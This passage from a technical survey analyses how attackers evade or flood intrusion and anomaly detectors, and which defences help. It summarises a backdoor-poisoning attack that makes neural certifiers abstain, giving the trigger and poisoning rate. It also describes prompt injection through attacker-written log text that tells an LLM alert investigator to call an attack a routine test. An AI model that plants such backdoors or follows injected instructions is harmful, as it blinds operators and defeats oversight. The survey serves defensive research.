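where the worst case is over all changes in the perturbation set. Training on disguised attacks only is roughly the case $c_{\text{false}} = 0$. A positive value would make the training resist both attacks, although the model then has to share its capacity between them.

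The costs are hard to choose because the matrix gives each type of error a fixed cost, however often it occurs. The first false alarm of the day may take an analyst ten minutes to check, but by the thousandth, analysts may be too busy to notice an intrusion. A value of $c_{\text{false}}$ based on the first alarm would badly underestimate the harm from a flood of them.

### Rule checkers beside a model

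Plant operators can run fixed rules alongside a neural detector and raise an alarm if either detects a problem. An evader then has to get past both. In Jia and colleagues' SWaT experiments, the attack needed a separate search to pass every rule. Zhang and colleagues apply the same logic, letting a connection through only if all three of their networks classify it as harmless.

An attacker who wants false alarms has to set off only the rules or the model, not both. Suppose each raises a false alarm in 0.1% of seconds, independently of the other. Together they raise one in about 0.2% of seconds, or about 173 times a day instead of 86. An attacker can deliberately add more, and the rules may be the easier target because a single reading can violate a rule, whereas a running sum needs a large or persistent error to raise an alarm. For example, if a rule requires the inflow valve to open within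 12 seconds of a low tank level, the attacker only has to change the detector's copy of the valve reading to "closed" at the right moment.

Each rule alarm identifies a specific rule and device, so an operator can inspect the device, such as a valve, and dismiss the alarm. This is much harder when the alarm is only a high score from a neural network. The advantage may not help much if the attacker can break many different rules in turn.

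### Detectors that decline to decide

A certifier is a program that tries to prove that no small change to an input would alter a model's decision. Some systems run one on every input and accept only decisions with a proof. Otherwise, the model abstains and a fallback, such as a person or a slower program, takes over. If an evader alters malware so that it falls just on the harmless side of the decision boundary, the certifier finds no proof, so the file goes to the fallback instead of being accepted as harmless.

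Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, show how an attacker can turn this caution against the operator. If the model abstains on a share $a$ of inputs, the average cost per input is

$$c_{\text{total}} = c_{\text{model}} + a\,c_{\text{fallback}}.$$

A person takes perhaps a thousand times as long as a model to judge an input, so the second term dominates when $a$ is large. Lorenz and colleagues give the example of an app store that sends every uncertified app to human reviewers. An attacker who makes many apps uncertifiable can overload the reviewers and delay everyone's updates.

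The attack plants a backdoor, a hidden weakness that responds to a chosen trigger. In the experiments, the trigger was a white 4-by-4-pixel square in the corner of an image. In one version, the attacker adds training images with this square and random labels, amounting to 1% of the data. The model cannot learn a consistent answer for such images, so its decisions on them have narrow margins and the certifier cannot certify them. In the other version, the attacker trains the model, for example as a supplier, and optimises it to be uncertifiable when the trigger is present.

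With 1% poisoned data, the share of triggered handwritten digits that the certifier could approve fell by up to 77 percentage points. In one typical case, it fell from 97.2% to 33.8% for a network trained specifically for certification. Approval of normal images hardly changed, so an operator testing the model on clean data would notice little wrong. On traffic signs, the share fell from 83.0% to 40.8% for the same kind of network. The direct attack reduced approval by up to 95 points, though the network could still classify 98.6% of the triggered digits correctly. The paper's abstract wrongly attributes the 95-point drop to 1% poisoned data.

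Suppose the app store received 10,000 apps a day and its certifier performed as in the typical case. Reviewers would normally see 280 apps a day, but they would see about 1,550 if the attacker hid the trigger in a software library used by 2,000 of the apps. These figures only illustrate the mechanism, since Lorenz and colleagues tested images, not malware.

An attacker may not need a backdoor to cause false alarms. A certifier rejects harmless inputs that lie too close to the boundary, so the attacker only has to move an input near the boundary, not across it. In the earlier example with a threshold of 1, the proof covered harmless scores only up to 0.8, so any input that scores above 0.8 is sent to a person.

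Three existing backdoor defences had little effect. Removing the least active neurons worked best, but the certifier still approved only 38% of triggered digits, compared with 91% of normal ones. The other two failed to detect the backdoor because they look for triggers that push inputs towards one class, whereas this trigger only lowers the model's confidence.

Lorenz and colleagues propose two remedies. One is a proven limit on how often an attacker can force the model to abstain, which they leave to future work. The other is a fallback that can handle the full load, not just the occasional difficult case. This is feasible if the fallback is a simpler program. If it is a team of analysts, the operator would need enough of them to judge every input, and would then have little need for the detector.

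## Defences that contain false alarms but not evasion

An operator can also leave the detector as it is and change what happens to its alarms. Software can drop repeated alarms, check whether the suspicious activity had any effect, or rank the queue so that analysts read the most likely attacks first. These steps come after the detector's decision, so they do not help against an attack that raises no alarm. Most of them also discard or delay alarms, so analysts may miss an intruder that the detector caught.

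### Limiting how many alarms get through

Tedesco and Aickelin limit floods with a token bucket, an algorithm for controlling the rate of network traffic. Their bucket gains one token a second and holds at most ten. Each alert uses one token, and when the bucket is empty, the detector drops the alert. A short burst of genuine alerts gets through, but a flood soon empties the bucket. On their recording of a flood, the limit cut alerts from 300,299 to 109 and the data written from 472 MB to 172 KB.

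The flood set off about 3,750 alerts a second, and the bucket let through about one. If a single bucket served all alerts, one true alert during the flood would have roughly a 1 in 3,750 chance of reaching anyone. The detector can keep a separate bucket for each signature, but then the attacker only has to flood the signature that the real attack will match, which is easy for anyone who has the rule file.

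The detector can also save the first excess alert and count the rest, so the analyst sees one line with a total. In the same test, also storing the exact time of every alert would have taken 755 KB. Combining alerts this way works best when they are identical, and an attacker can make them differ by filling the packets with random data. Even if the full record survives on disk, a true alert is one of thousands behind a single line, and staff may find it only after the damage is done.

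The limit helps the sensor more than the analysts, because one alert a second is still 3,600 an hour. The analysts in the earlier example would need more than three days to read that many.

Tedesco and Aickelin (2008), in *Strategic Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems*, acknowledge that simply limiting alerts can drop important ones and so help an attacker hide. To address this, they use an attack graph, which maps the steps an intruder could take through a particular network. Each exploit in the graph combines a weakness, a machine that has it and a machine from which the attack could come. Arrows lead from each exploit to what the intruder gains, and from those gains to the exploits they make possible. Software builds the graph from a scan of the network for known weaknesses.

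Each exploit has its own bucket, so a flood against one machine no longer uses up the tokens for an alert about another. Alerts that match nothing in the graph share a bucket with others of the same signature, so an intruder who uses a weakness that the scan missed gets less scrutiny.

This version adds two tokens a second to each bucket, which holds up to 20, and it cut 300,741 alerts to 696. Each bucket can pass about 180 alerts during an 80-second flood, so 696 is about four buckets' worth. A flood spread over 500 exploits, each with its own bucket, could get about 90,000 alerts through.

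The test also could not show whether the graph keeps the alerts that matter. Tedesco and Aickelin (2008), in *Data Reduction in Intrusion Alert Correlation*, report the same figures and explain that the recording contained no multi-step attacks, so they had to invent plausible consequences for each attacked machine to test the algorithm. The figures are good evidence that the method reduces a flood of alerts, but nobody has measured how often it would keep the alerts from a real intrusion.

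### Keeping an alarm only if something happened

A successful attack often changes what a server sends back. For instance, if someone tricks a web application into running a database command, the reply may be a table of passwords instead of the usual page. Bolzoni and Etalle's APHRODITE therefore adds an anomaly detector on the server's output. When the detector on incoming traffic raises an alarm, APHRODITE holds the alarm and examines the reply on the same connection. It forwards the alarm if the reply looks abnormal and otherwise discards it.

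They tested it with two input detectors, Snort and their own anomaly detector POSEIDON, on a 1999 US military test set and on traffic to a university web server:

| Traffic | Input detector | False alarms without APHRODITE | False alarms with APHRODITE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web, military test set | Snort | 599 | 5 |
| File transfer, military test set | Snort | 875 | 317 |
| Remote login, military test set | Snort | 391 | 6 |
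| Web, military test set | POSEIDON | 15 | 0 |
| File transfer, military test set | POSEIDON | 3,303 | 373 |
| Remote login, military test set | POSEIDON | 63,776 | 56,885 |
| Mail, military test set | POSEIDON | 6,476 | 2,797 |
| Web, university server | POSEIDON | 1,683 | 774 |

The number of false alarms fell by more than half in every case except remote login with POSEIDON, where it fell by 11%. The detection rate did not change, partly because Bolzoni and Etalle report the lowest false positive rate they found that left the detection rate intact. Choosing that result requires knowing which alarms were real, so an operator setting the threshold in advance might lose some true alarms.

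APHRODITE cannot catch attacks that the input detector misses. With or without APHRODITE, Snort caught only 32% of the file-transfer attacks and 27% of the remote-login attacks.

It can also discard a true alarm if the attack leaves the reply normal. An intruder could plant a back door through a web form while the server returns its usual confirmation page, then collect data over another connection. Someone who logs in with a stolen password gets the same replies as the account's owner.

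To avoid some of these mistakes, APHRODITE forwards an alarm regardless of the reply if the incoming data were extremely unusual or if one connection set off many alarms. It also forwards the alarm if no reply arrives, because the attack may have crashed the server. An attacker who wants to cause false alarms can exploit each of these exceptions. For instance, a long run of one repeated character, the APHRODITE paper's example of an easy false alarm, may be unusual enough for the alarm to be forwarded even when the reply is normal.

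### Waiting for several alarms in a row

An operator can require five consecutive alarms before the system reports anything. Suppose a detector judges each second separately and raises an accidental alarm in 1% of seconds, or 864 times a day. If the alarms are independent, the probability of five in a row is $0.01^5$, so the system would report an accidental alarm about once in 300 years.

In practice, accidental alarms tend to cluster, because whatever confuses the detector usually lasts a while. In the live test by Erba and colleagues, the two false alarms lasted ten minutes each, and this rule would have reported both. The rule also does little against an attacker who controls a sensor and wants to cause false alarms, since they only have to hold the false value for five seconds instead of one. It mainly stops attackers who can disturb single readings but cannot sustain the disturbance.

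The evader can set off the detector on four steps in a row without triggering a report. If the fifth step is normal, the count restarts, so the evader can repeat the pattern and act freely on 80% of steps. Requiring three alarms in any five consecutive steps cuts this to 40%, and accidental alarms would still trigger a report less than once a day in the example. The pattern is harder to keep up against a detector with memory because, as the water-level example showed, a correct reading that follows a false one can itself produce a large residual.

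How much four steps help the evader depends on the plant. *Survey and New Directions for Physics-Based Attack Detection in Control Systems* proposes comparing detectors by the trade-off between false alarms and the harm that undetected attacks can do, which is a sensible way to choose the number of steps. *Attacks Against Process Control Systems* (Cárdenas, Amin and colleagues, 2011) simulated a chemical reactor that becomes unsafe above a pressure of 3,000 kPa. An attacker who reported the lowest possible pressure needed about 20 hours to push the real pressure past that limit. Four seconds would make no difference there, though the repeated pattern might still raise the pressure, but more slowly. In a car, a single forged brake command could cause harm within four messages.

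### Ranking alarms by risk

Analysts who cannot read every alarm can at least read them in a good order. Risk-based alerting, which is popular among users of the security software Splunk, scores alarms by their context instead of judging each one alone. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, made the first systematic test of it. They reduced the practitioners' rules to three assumptions and added two of their own. An alarm is more likely to be real if:

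- the rule that raised it has a high severity level
- many alarms concern the same machine at about the same time
- several different rules fire on that machine at about the same time
- alarms of this type are rare
- alarms of this type do not recur at regular intervals

Each assumption gives a score between 0 and 1, and the final score is a weighted average. The weights for each of the eight datasets came from the other seven, so that the method was not tested on data used to tune it. The main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen true alarm ranks above a randomly chosen false one. It averaged 0.92, compared with 0.72 for ranking by severity alone. Of the individual scores, the variety of rules did best, at 0.87, while rarity and irregular timing did little better than chance.

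The advantage of ranking alarms by risk score instead of severity is clearest when analysts can read only the top tenth of the queue. In one dataset, 44 of 9,186 alarms were true. Ranking by risk score put 43 of them in the top tenth, while ranking by severity put about 29 there. In another dataset, with 51 true alarms among 1,819, the figures were 50 and about 8. Even with the risk score, fewer than 5% of the alarms in the first dataset's top tenth were true.

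The best version scores each alarm using the alarms before and after it, so its scores are delayed, in some cases by up to half a day. With only past alarms, AUROC fell to 0.75. Seven of the datasets come from testbeds with simulated users, but the method did equally well on the eighth, which the researchers recorded at a real company during a simulated attack.

An intruder who knows the method can space out the steps of an attack so that few alarms occur close together. Uetz and colleagues point out that this is difficult, because one step often sets off several rules at once.

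They also consider decoys, such as a noisy attack on a web server while the intruder moves quietly through other machines, and argue that these would work equally well without ranking. This seems too generous to ranking, because a flood like Stick's sets off many different rules on one machine within minutes, and the two signs this raises, volume and variety, carry about two thirds of the weight.

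In the earlier example, analysts who read 1,000 of about 10,000 alarms at random saw, on average, 1.8 of the 18 real ones. If they instead read the 1,000 top-ranked alarms, and 9,000 decoys all ranked above the real ones, they would see none. The attacker would have to aim the decoys at a different machine, since alarms on the same machine would also raise the score of the real ones. None of the eight datasets contains a flood meant to mislead the ranking.

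### When the attacker knows the ranking

If analysts investigate alarms in a fixed order, an attacker who knows that order can choose attacks whose alarms they will not reach. For example, if they examine only alarms about the most valuable servers, an intruder can work undisturbed on the others. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Alert Prioritization* (Laszka, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2017) models the ranking as a game. The defender chooses how to order the types of alarm, given a limited budget for investigations. The attacker knows this policy and picks the attack with the highest expected gain. The defender's best strategy is usually to randomise the order, with probabilities chosen so that the attacker cannot count on any attack going uninvestigated.

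Their real data came from a hospital, where alarms flag staff who open the records of, for example, a colleague or a neighbour. The three departments they studied had about 20,600 false alarms each working day between 8 a.m. and 4 p.m. They sampled 12 patients and listed which of six types of alarm would go off if somebody improperly opened each patient's record. Opening one patient's record would set off only the neighbour alarm, and opening another's would set off only an alarm about primary-care staff.

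Their figures show why random order helps. To catch improper access to all 12 records, staff would have to read every alarm of four of the six types, about 12,500 a day. Suppose they can read 5,000. In a fixed order, they would get through two types at most, and a snooper who knew the order could open some records with no risk of discovery. If they vary the order at random so that each of the four types gets an equal share of attention, any snooper faces about a 40% chance of discovery.

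Finding the best probabilities is computationally hard, but a faster approximate method came very close to the optimum in tests. *Don't Bury your Head in Warnings* (2017) similarly uses game theory to assign analysts to alarms.

*Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019) assumes an even stronger attacker, who also knows the current state of the detection system. The method trains two neural networks, one for the defender and one for the attacker, to find each side's best reply to the other's current strategy. It adds these replies to each side's options and repeats this until it approaches an equilibrium, where neither side can gain much by changing strategy. In case studies on fraud and intrusion detection, the resulting policies performed well against adaptive attackers.

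Laszka and colleagues assume that the number of false alarms follows a known distribution and does not depend on the attacker. An attacker who floods the system with false alarms violates that assumption. Doubling the number of alarms of every type would cut the chance of discovery in the example from 40% to 20%. Their model also allows for attacks that raise no alarm, which have no chance of detection under any ordering.

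### Letting AI judge the alarms

A machine-learning model can remove false alarms before anyone reads them. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* reports results for DeepCASE, which groups alarms by the events that preceded them so that analysts can judge a whole group at once. On real company data, DeepCASE cut analysts' workload by 90.5% and underestimated the risk in fewer than 0.001% of cases. Another system in the paper cut false positives by 53%, also on company data.

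Such a filter is itself a detector that takes alarms as input, so an attacker can try to evade it too. With DeepCASE, an attacker could add events before the attack so that the attack's alarm is placed in a harmless group. According to the survey, evasion of these filters is critical and underexplored, and studies of filters in production seldom report any defence against it. The measured reductions therefore apply to ordinary false alarms, and those an attacker triggers deliberately might be harder to remove.

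Newer systems let a language model investigate. In Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, the model receives a vague alarm, chooses which searches to run on the logs, summarises the findings and gives a verdict. The alarm read only "Suspicious behaviour". The researchers ran four small models 100 times each on logs from a web server during an attack, and 100 times on logs from a quiet period:

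| Model | Attack judged malicious | Attack judged benign | Quiet period judged benign | Quiet period judged uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 94% | 0% | 89% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 | 81% | 4% | 52% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3 | 95% | 3% | 85% | 14% |

Without the searches, none of the models ever recognised the attack. With them, GPT-5-mini caught the attack every time, but it would have saved the analysts no work because it also referred every harmless case to a person. The 100 runs repeat a single scenario, so they measure how consistent each model is on that scenario, not how it would handle other attacks. Much stronger models are now available.

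A flood of false alarms is easier to handle when each alarm is cheap to investigate. A hundred runs cost less than $10, so investigating 9,000 false alarms would cost under $900. If Claude 3 Haiku did as well on them as in the test, about 990 would still need a person, roughly what the analysts in the earlier example can read in a day. But the quiet period contained no imitation attacks, and a flood built to look like intrusions would probably leave far more cases uncertain.

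The logs also contain text the attacker wrote, including the usernames from failed logins. An attacker could use this text to instruct the model, for example, to call the activity a routine test. Eilertsen and colleagues list this weakness, known as prompt injection, among the unsolved problems.

### Responses that do little harm

If a false alarm does little harm, an attacker gains little by causing one. Suppose a system blocks a suspicious address for ten minutes instead of permanently. An attacker then needs 144 false alarms instead of one to keep a legitimate user out for a day, and somebody is more likely to notice. But a real intruder can also return after ten minutes.

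Cárdenas and colleagues designed an automatic response to alarms for their chemical reactor. Their detector runs a CUSUM on the residuals of a linear model, and when a sensor's cumulative sum passes its threshold, the controller replaces that sensor's reading with the model's estimate. If the alarm is true, the attacker loses control of the reading. If it is false, the controller uses a slightly wrong value instead of a correct one until the response ends. The researchers treated the safety of the response as a separate thing to check, because it must not drive the reactor into an unsafe state.

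Another of their experiments suggests that this reactor tolerates such errors well. They interrupted the sensor data for 20 hours while the controller kept using the last value it had received. In 20 runs, the pressure never exceeded 2,900 kPa. A frozen value is normally a worse substitute than a model's estimate, so a false alarm would probably do little damage here.

Other plants may tolerate false alarms less well. The linear model is accurate only near normal operation, so an attacker could set off a false alarm and then disturb the process while the controller relies on the model's estimates. A system that is unstable without its controller, such as the balanced rod in Khazraei and Pajic's simulation, would soon fail without real measurements.

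The response also does nothing to stop an attacker who keeps the sum at or below the threshold. Cárdenas and colleagues describe both patterns from the running-sum example, the large early error and the constant small one. They also describe a geometric attack, which starts with tiny errors and ends with the largest. In all three, the controller keeps acting on the false reading.

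## Defences that act on both attacks, and how to measure robustness to each

Changes to the detector itself can make both attacks harder, unlike steps that only change what happens after an alarm. Moving the threshold is the simplest such change, but it makes one attack harder only by making the other easier.

### Moving the threshold

The *EcoDefender* design rules out evasion with a limit $L$ on how fast the score can change. The same limit gives an attack that scores $s_m$ and a harmless input that scores $s_b$ the following margins, and no change smaller than its margin can move either input across the threshold $\tau$:

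$$\frac{s_m-\tau}{L} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\tau-s_b}{L}.$$

With $L = 2$, $s_m = 9$, $s_b = 2$ and $\tau = 5$, the margins are 2 for the attack and 1.5 for the harmless input. Raising $\tau$ to 6 swaps them. Their sum stays at 3.5 because it equals $(s_m - s_b)/L$, which does not depend on $\tau$.

The margins of two inputs a distance $d$ apart add up to at most $d$, because their scores differ by at most $Ld$. If a change of size 3 turns a harmful input into a harmless-looking one, the margins that a detector of this kind guarantees for the two inputs cannot add up to more than 3.

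Below the ceiling, a designer can raise both margins by lowering $L$. If $L$ fell to 1 in the example and the scores stayed the same, the margins at $\tau = 5$ would double to 4 and 3. Dividing every score by two would not help, since it also halves the gap between $s_m$ and $s_b$. Training has to make the score less sensitive while keeping the scores of attacks and harmless inputs apart, for instance by capping how much each layer of a network can amplify its input. The cap also makes sharp distinctions harder to learn, so the network may make more errors when nobody is attacking.

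### Voting

An operator can run several detectors and raise an alarm only if enough of them agree. Take three independent detectors, each with a miss rate of 0.1 and a false alarm rate of 0.01, scoring a plant once a second:

| Rule for raising an alarm | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Accidental false alarms a day | Detectors an evader must silence | Detectors a false-alarm attacker must set off |
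|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 0.1 | 0.01 | 864 | 1 | 1 |
| Any one of three | 0.001 | 0.0297 | about 2,570 | 3 | 1 |
| Two of three | 0.028 | 0.0003 | about 26 | 2 | 2 |
| All three | 0.271 | 0.000001 | about 0.1 | 1 | 3 |

If an alarm needs $k$ votes out of $n$, a false-alarm attacker has to set off $k$ detectors and an evader has to silence $n-k+1$. These add up to $n+1$, so changing $k$ makes one attack harder and the other easier, just as moving the threshold does. Adding detectors raises the total, so with a two-of-three vote either attacker has to manipulate two detectors instead of the one needed against a single detector.

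The error rates hold only if the detectors fail independently. Suppose each detector still misses 10% of attacks overall, but all three share a blind spot covering 5% of attacks. The miss rate then doubles to about 5.8% if two of the three must raise an alarm, and rises fiftyfold to 5% if one alarm is enough. An attacker who finds the blind spot can evade all three detectors every time, so they offer no more protection there than one.

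Detectors trained on similar data tend to share weaknesses, as Zizzo and colleagues found when they reused their false data against a second LSTM. Using different kinds of model may not prevent this. Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, trained a neural network and a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, on 1.2 million connection records. The forest classified 99.98% of normal test records correctly, but its accuracy fell to about 27% on records with very small changes computed to fool the neural network. The network itself still classified 95.5% of the changed records correctly.

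A real attacker would probably do less damage, because the 30 features include each connection's identifier and timestamp. A tiny shift in the timestamp might move a record from the period of one attack into that of another, since a forest splits on exact values, but an intruder cannot rewrite the detector's clock. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that different designs fail independently. Voters that use different data, such as network traffic and physical readings, are safer because an attacker has to falsify both.

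### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing adds noise to many copies of an input, scores every copy and uses the median score. An attacker's small change shifts all the noisy copies slightly, but most of them still look like noisy copies of the original, so the median cannot move far. This gives a two-sided certificate, a proof that no allowed change can hide a given attack or turn a given harmless input into a false alarm. The certificates from convex networks prove only that an attack cannot be hidden.

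*Fortifying Time Series* applies the method to anomaly detectors that score windows of 50 time steps. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise and $r$ the size of the attacker's change, measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes to all readings in the window. The altered window's median score then lies between the $\Phi(-r/\sigma)$ and $\Phi(r/\sigma)$ percentiles of the original window's noisy scores, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For $r = \sigma$, these are the 16th and 84th percentiles. If an attack's 16th percentile is above the threshold, no change of size $\sigma$ can hide it. If a harmless window's 84th percentile is at or below the threshold, no such change can cause a false alarm.

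The paper then converts $r$ into a distance under dynamic time warping, so that the certificate also covers shifts in timing. Each reading has some slack, which is how far it could move and still lie within the range of its neighbours over the previous and next few steps. Let $R$ be the combined size of all the slacks (again a root of summed squares) and $M$ the largest one. If $r \le R$, the certificate proves nothing. Otherwise the certified distance is

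$$\sqrt{M^2 + r^2 - R^2} - M.$$

This formula overstates the provable distance. Its derivation assumes that an attacker who goes beyond the slack needs the smallest excess when all of it is on one reading. Spreading the excess over all the readings, in proportion to their slack, requires a smaller total, so the distance provable by this argument is only $r - R$. With 50 readings, a slack of 0.05 for each and $r = 0.5$, the formula gives 0.31 but the provable distance is 0.15. The published distances are therefore probably too large. The published shares of windows that have a certificate still hold, because the formula and $r - R$ are both positive whenever $r > R$.

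These are some of the results for three existing detectors, with the F1 score before and after smoothing:

| Data | Detector | F1 without smoothing | F1 with smoothing | Windows with a certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite telemetry (SMAP) | COUTA | 0.794 | 0.961 | 51% |
| Mars rover telemetry (MSL) | COUTA | 0.911 | 0.706 | 56% |
| Server loads (SMD) | TimesNet | 0.827 | 0.755 | 57% |
| Water data (NIPS-TS-WATER) | DeepSVDD | 0.512 | 0.513 | 99% |
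| Credit-card payments | COUTA | 0.192 | 0.003 | almost 100% |

Smoothing raised F1 in 13 of the 24 combinations of data and detector and lowered it in the other 11, so its effect on F1 without an attacker is hard to predict. More noise gives larger certificates but eventually makes the detector worse. On the server data, raising $\sigma$ from 0.5 to 2 increased the share of certified windows for COUTA from 78% to 95%, but cut F1 from 0.624 to 0.315. Longer windows also weaken the guarantee, since every extra reading loosens the bound. The share of server windows with a certificate fell from 93% with 10 time steps to 41% with 200.

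A certificate protects a decision whether or not the decision is correct. Almost every window in the card-payment row has a certificate, but the protected decisions are nearly worthless. Only 0.17% of the payments are anomalous, and a detector that raised an alarm on every payment would also score about 0.003.

The false-alarm side of the guarantee is also weaker than the percentages suggest. About 49% of the satellite windows have no certificate, and only 13% of the data are anomalous, so at least 41% of the harmless windows are uncertified. Each certificate covers only one window, and a false-alarm attacker needs just one unprotected window in a stream. If 99% of harmless windows had certificates, a ten-minute stream of 600 harmless windows would still contain about six uncertified ones.

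### Smoothing for network traffic

Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, uses a version of the method that takes a vote. A language model reads a description of a network connection and names its class, such as normal traffic or denial of service. The system repeats this on 200 noisy copies and returns the most common answer. If a share $p$ of the noisy copies gives that answer, no change smaller than

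$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter it. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.9$ this is 0.32. Because the system can only estimate $p$ from its 200 copies, even a unanimous vote proves no more than 0.456.

Li's threat model includes only evasion attacks, but the proof holds for whichever class wins the vote, so it also covers harmless connections. The table gives the share of connections that the system classified correctly and certified against changes of up to 0.05. The figures for harmless connections follow from Li's averages for all classes and for the malicious classes.

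| Data | Model | Malicious connections | Harmless connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018 | LLaMA3-8B | 82% | about 59% |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | Qwen3-8B | 73% | about 51% |
| HIKARI-2021 | LLaMA3-8B | 72% | about 100% |
| HIKARI-2021 | Qwen3-8B | 100% | 100% |

Each class had only 40 test connections, so its figure could be off by 15 points. The gap in the first two rows still matters because harmless traffic is much more common. At a site with a million events a day, about 400,000 (41%) would have no guarantee, though the classifier already misclassifies some of these.

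Li adds noise only to features that a remote attacker can set directly, such as the number and size of the packets they send. This suits an evader who changes their own traffic. A false-alarm attacker on the route between two other machines can delay packets in both directions. This alters timing features that Li leaves out for CIC-IDS-2018, so the certificate does not cover such changes. Adding noise to every feature would cover them. With models trained for that kind of noise, this approach did better than Li's method on some datasets and worse on others.

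The system abstains when the vote is too close, and the certificate does not prevent an attacker from causing an abstention. If the operator treats abstentions as alarms, it becomes easier to cause false alarms, and if the operator lets those connections through, evasion becomes easier. LLaMA3-8B abstained on 8% of the CIC-IDS-2018 connections without any attack.

The language models needed training on noisy data. Models trained only on clean data reached 14% to 57% certified accuracy on the two datasets above. After Li fine-tuned them on each connection, harmless or malicious, together with two noisy copies that kept the correct label, the range rose to 68% to 100%. Ordinary accuracy fell slightly. On CIC-IDS-2018, the smoothed models classified 74% to 82% of connections correctly, depending on the noise, compared with about 84% for a clean-trained model. On a third dataset, from small networked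 devices, the two models reached only 4% and 10% certified accuracy with two noisy copies, but 76% and 69% with four. With LLaMA3-8B on CIC-IDS-2018, however, using four copies instead of two lowered certified accuracy from 76% to 61%.

Scoring each connection 200 times with an eight-billion-parameter model is too slow for live traffic, as Li acknowledges. The certificates can still help an operator compare detectors before installing one.

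### Limiting how long a model remembers a disturbance

False readings linger in an LSTM's memory, which can help both attackers, so a detector that forgets quickly denies them that advantage.

*Enhancing AI System Resiliency* (Yoshihara, Yamamoto et al., 2025) defines the recovery time of an LSTM as the time from the end of a disturbance until the output is back within a chosen tolerance of what it would have been without the disturbance. It bounds this time by comparing two copies of the model that have different memories but receive the same inputs from then on. The model's weights determine a matrix that limits how much the gap between the two memories can grow or shrink at each step. If the matrix's largest eigenvalue $\rho$ is below 1, the gap eventually shrinks by a factor of roughly $\rho$ per step, so at $\rho = 0.95$ it halves about every 14 steps. The bound depends only on the weights,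 so it holds for any disturbance within the allowed input range.

Ordinary training usually gives no such guarantee, so they add a penalty to the training loss whenever $\rho$ exceeds a chosen limit below 1. They tested this on a simulation of two connected water tanks, where the LSTM predicts the next water levels. For a short time they added a false pulse to both level readings:

| | Ordinary training | Training with the penalty | Training on random pulses of up to 10 |
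|---|---|---|---|
| Average prediction error | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.012 |
| Recovery time after a pulse of 1 | 21.3 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Recovery time after a pulse of 9 | 24.4 | 1.0 | 4.9 |
| Guaranteed upper limit on recovery time | none | 19.3 | none |
| Largest error caused by a pulse of 1 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Largest error caused by a pulse of 9 | 1.23 | 2.80 | 5.88 |

The times are probably in simulation units of 100 steps each. The penalty cut recovery time by more than 95% but raised prediction error by about 40%. The guaranteed limit on recovery time is about twenty times the measured recovery time, so the guarantee is weak, even though the model recovers quickly in practice.

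The last two rows matter for a detector. The penalised model recovers sooner after a disturbance but reacts two to seven times as strongly while it lasts. A running sum of errors grows with both their size and their duration, so the penalised model could raise more or fewer false alarms. Yoshihara and colleagues did not measure this, because they tested a prediction model without an alarm rule. The larger average error also forces the operator to raise the allowance $\kappa$, which gives an evader more room to act without triggering an alarm. A model that forgets within a hundred steps cannot connect events a thousand steps apart, which may help an intruder who spaces out their actions.

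The running sum has its own memory, which this training does not shorten. In the earlier example, the alarm outlasted a one-minute attack by three minutes, and capping the sum at 10 would reduce that to about 17 seconds. The cap is above the threshold, so it cannot delay the first alarm and does not help an evader before detection.

### Authenticating sensor data

The defences so far accept that an attacker can alter the detector's input, but authentication takes away some of that ability. Each sensor shares a secret key with the detector and sends a short code with every reading, computed from the key, the reading and a counter. The detector repeats the calculation and rejects any reading whose code does not match. Without the key, an attacker on the communication line cannot produce a valid code for a false value, and the counter lets the detector recognise replayed readings.

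Authenticating sensor readings with cryptographic codes shrinks the perturbation set for both attackers without making the detector less accurate. It would stop an attacker from altering readings between the controllers and the supervisory system, where Erba and colleagues hid physical attacks, provided that the sensors generate the codes and not the controllers. It would not stop someone who replaces a sensor, reprograms it or heats its probe, since the sensor would then sign the false value. It also does not help with ordinary network traffic, where the attacker is often a legitimate sender with a valid key or needs no key at all.

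An attacker on the line can still corrupt or block readings. If every failed code raises an intrusion alarm, the attacker can trigger one by flipping a single bit. But if the detector ignores failed readings, the attacker can withhold the measurements that would reveal the intrusion, as in Xu and Teng's combined attack. A sensible compromise is to report failed codes separately as communication faults, so that staff can check the cable and a burst of these reports does not obscure the detector's other alarms.

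### Training on both kinds of input

Adversarial training on disguised attacks alone tends to increase false alarms. Adding correctly labelled harmless inputs that were altered to look like attacks trains the model to resist both evasion and availability attacks. This corresponds to a positive $c_{\text{false}}$ in the cost formula based on Zhang and Evans's work. Li's noisy copies serve the same purpose with random changes instead of deliberate ones.

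*Robustness Testing of Data and Knowledge Driven Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhou, Kouzel and Alemzadeh, 2022) reports a similar result with safety rules for an artificial pancreas, which measures a diabetic patient's blood sugar and decides how much insulin to inject. A separate monitor blocks any decision that it predicts will lead to harm, whether the cause is an intruder or a broken pump. A false alarm can therefore stop a dose that the patient needs.

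They wrote twelve rules for unsafe decisions, such as continuing insulin when blood sugar is below 70. During training, they added a penalty for any difference between the monitor's output and the result of applying the rules. The penalty applies both when the monitor misses a decision that breaks a rule and when it raises an alarm that no rule supports.

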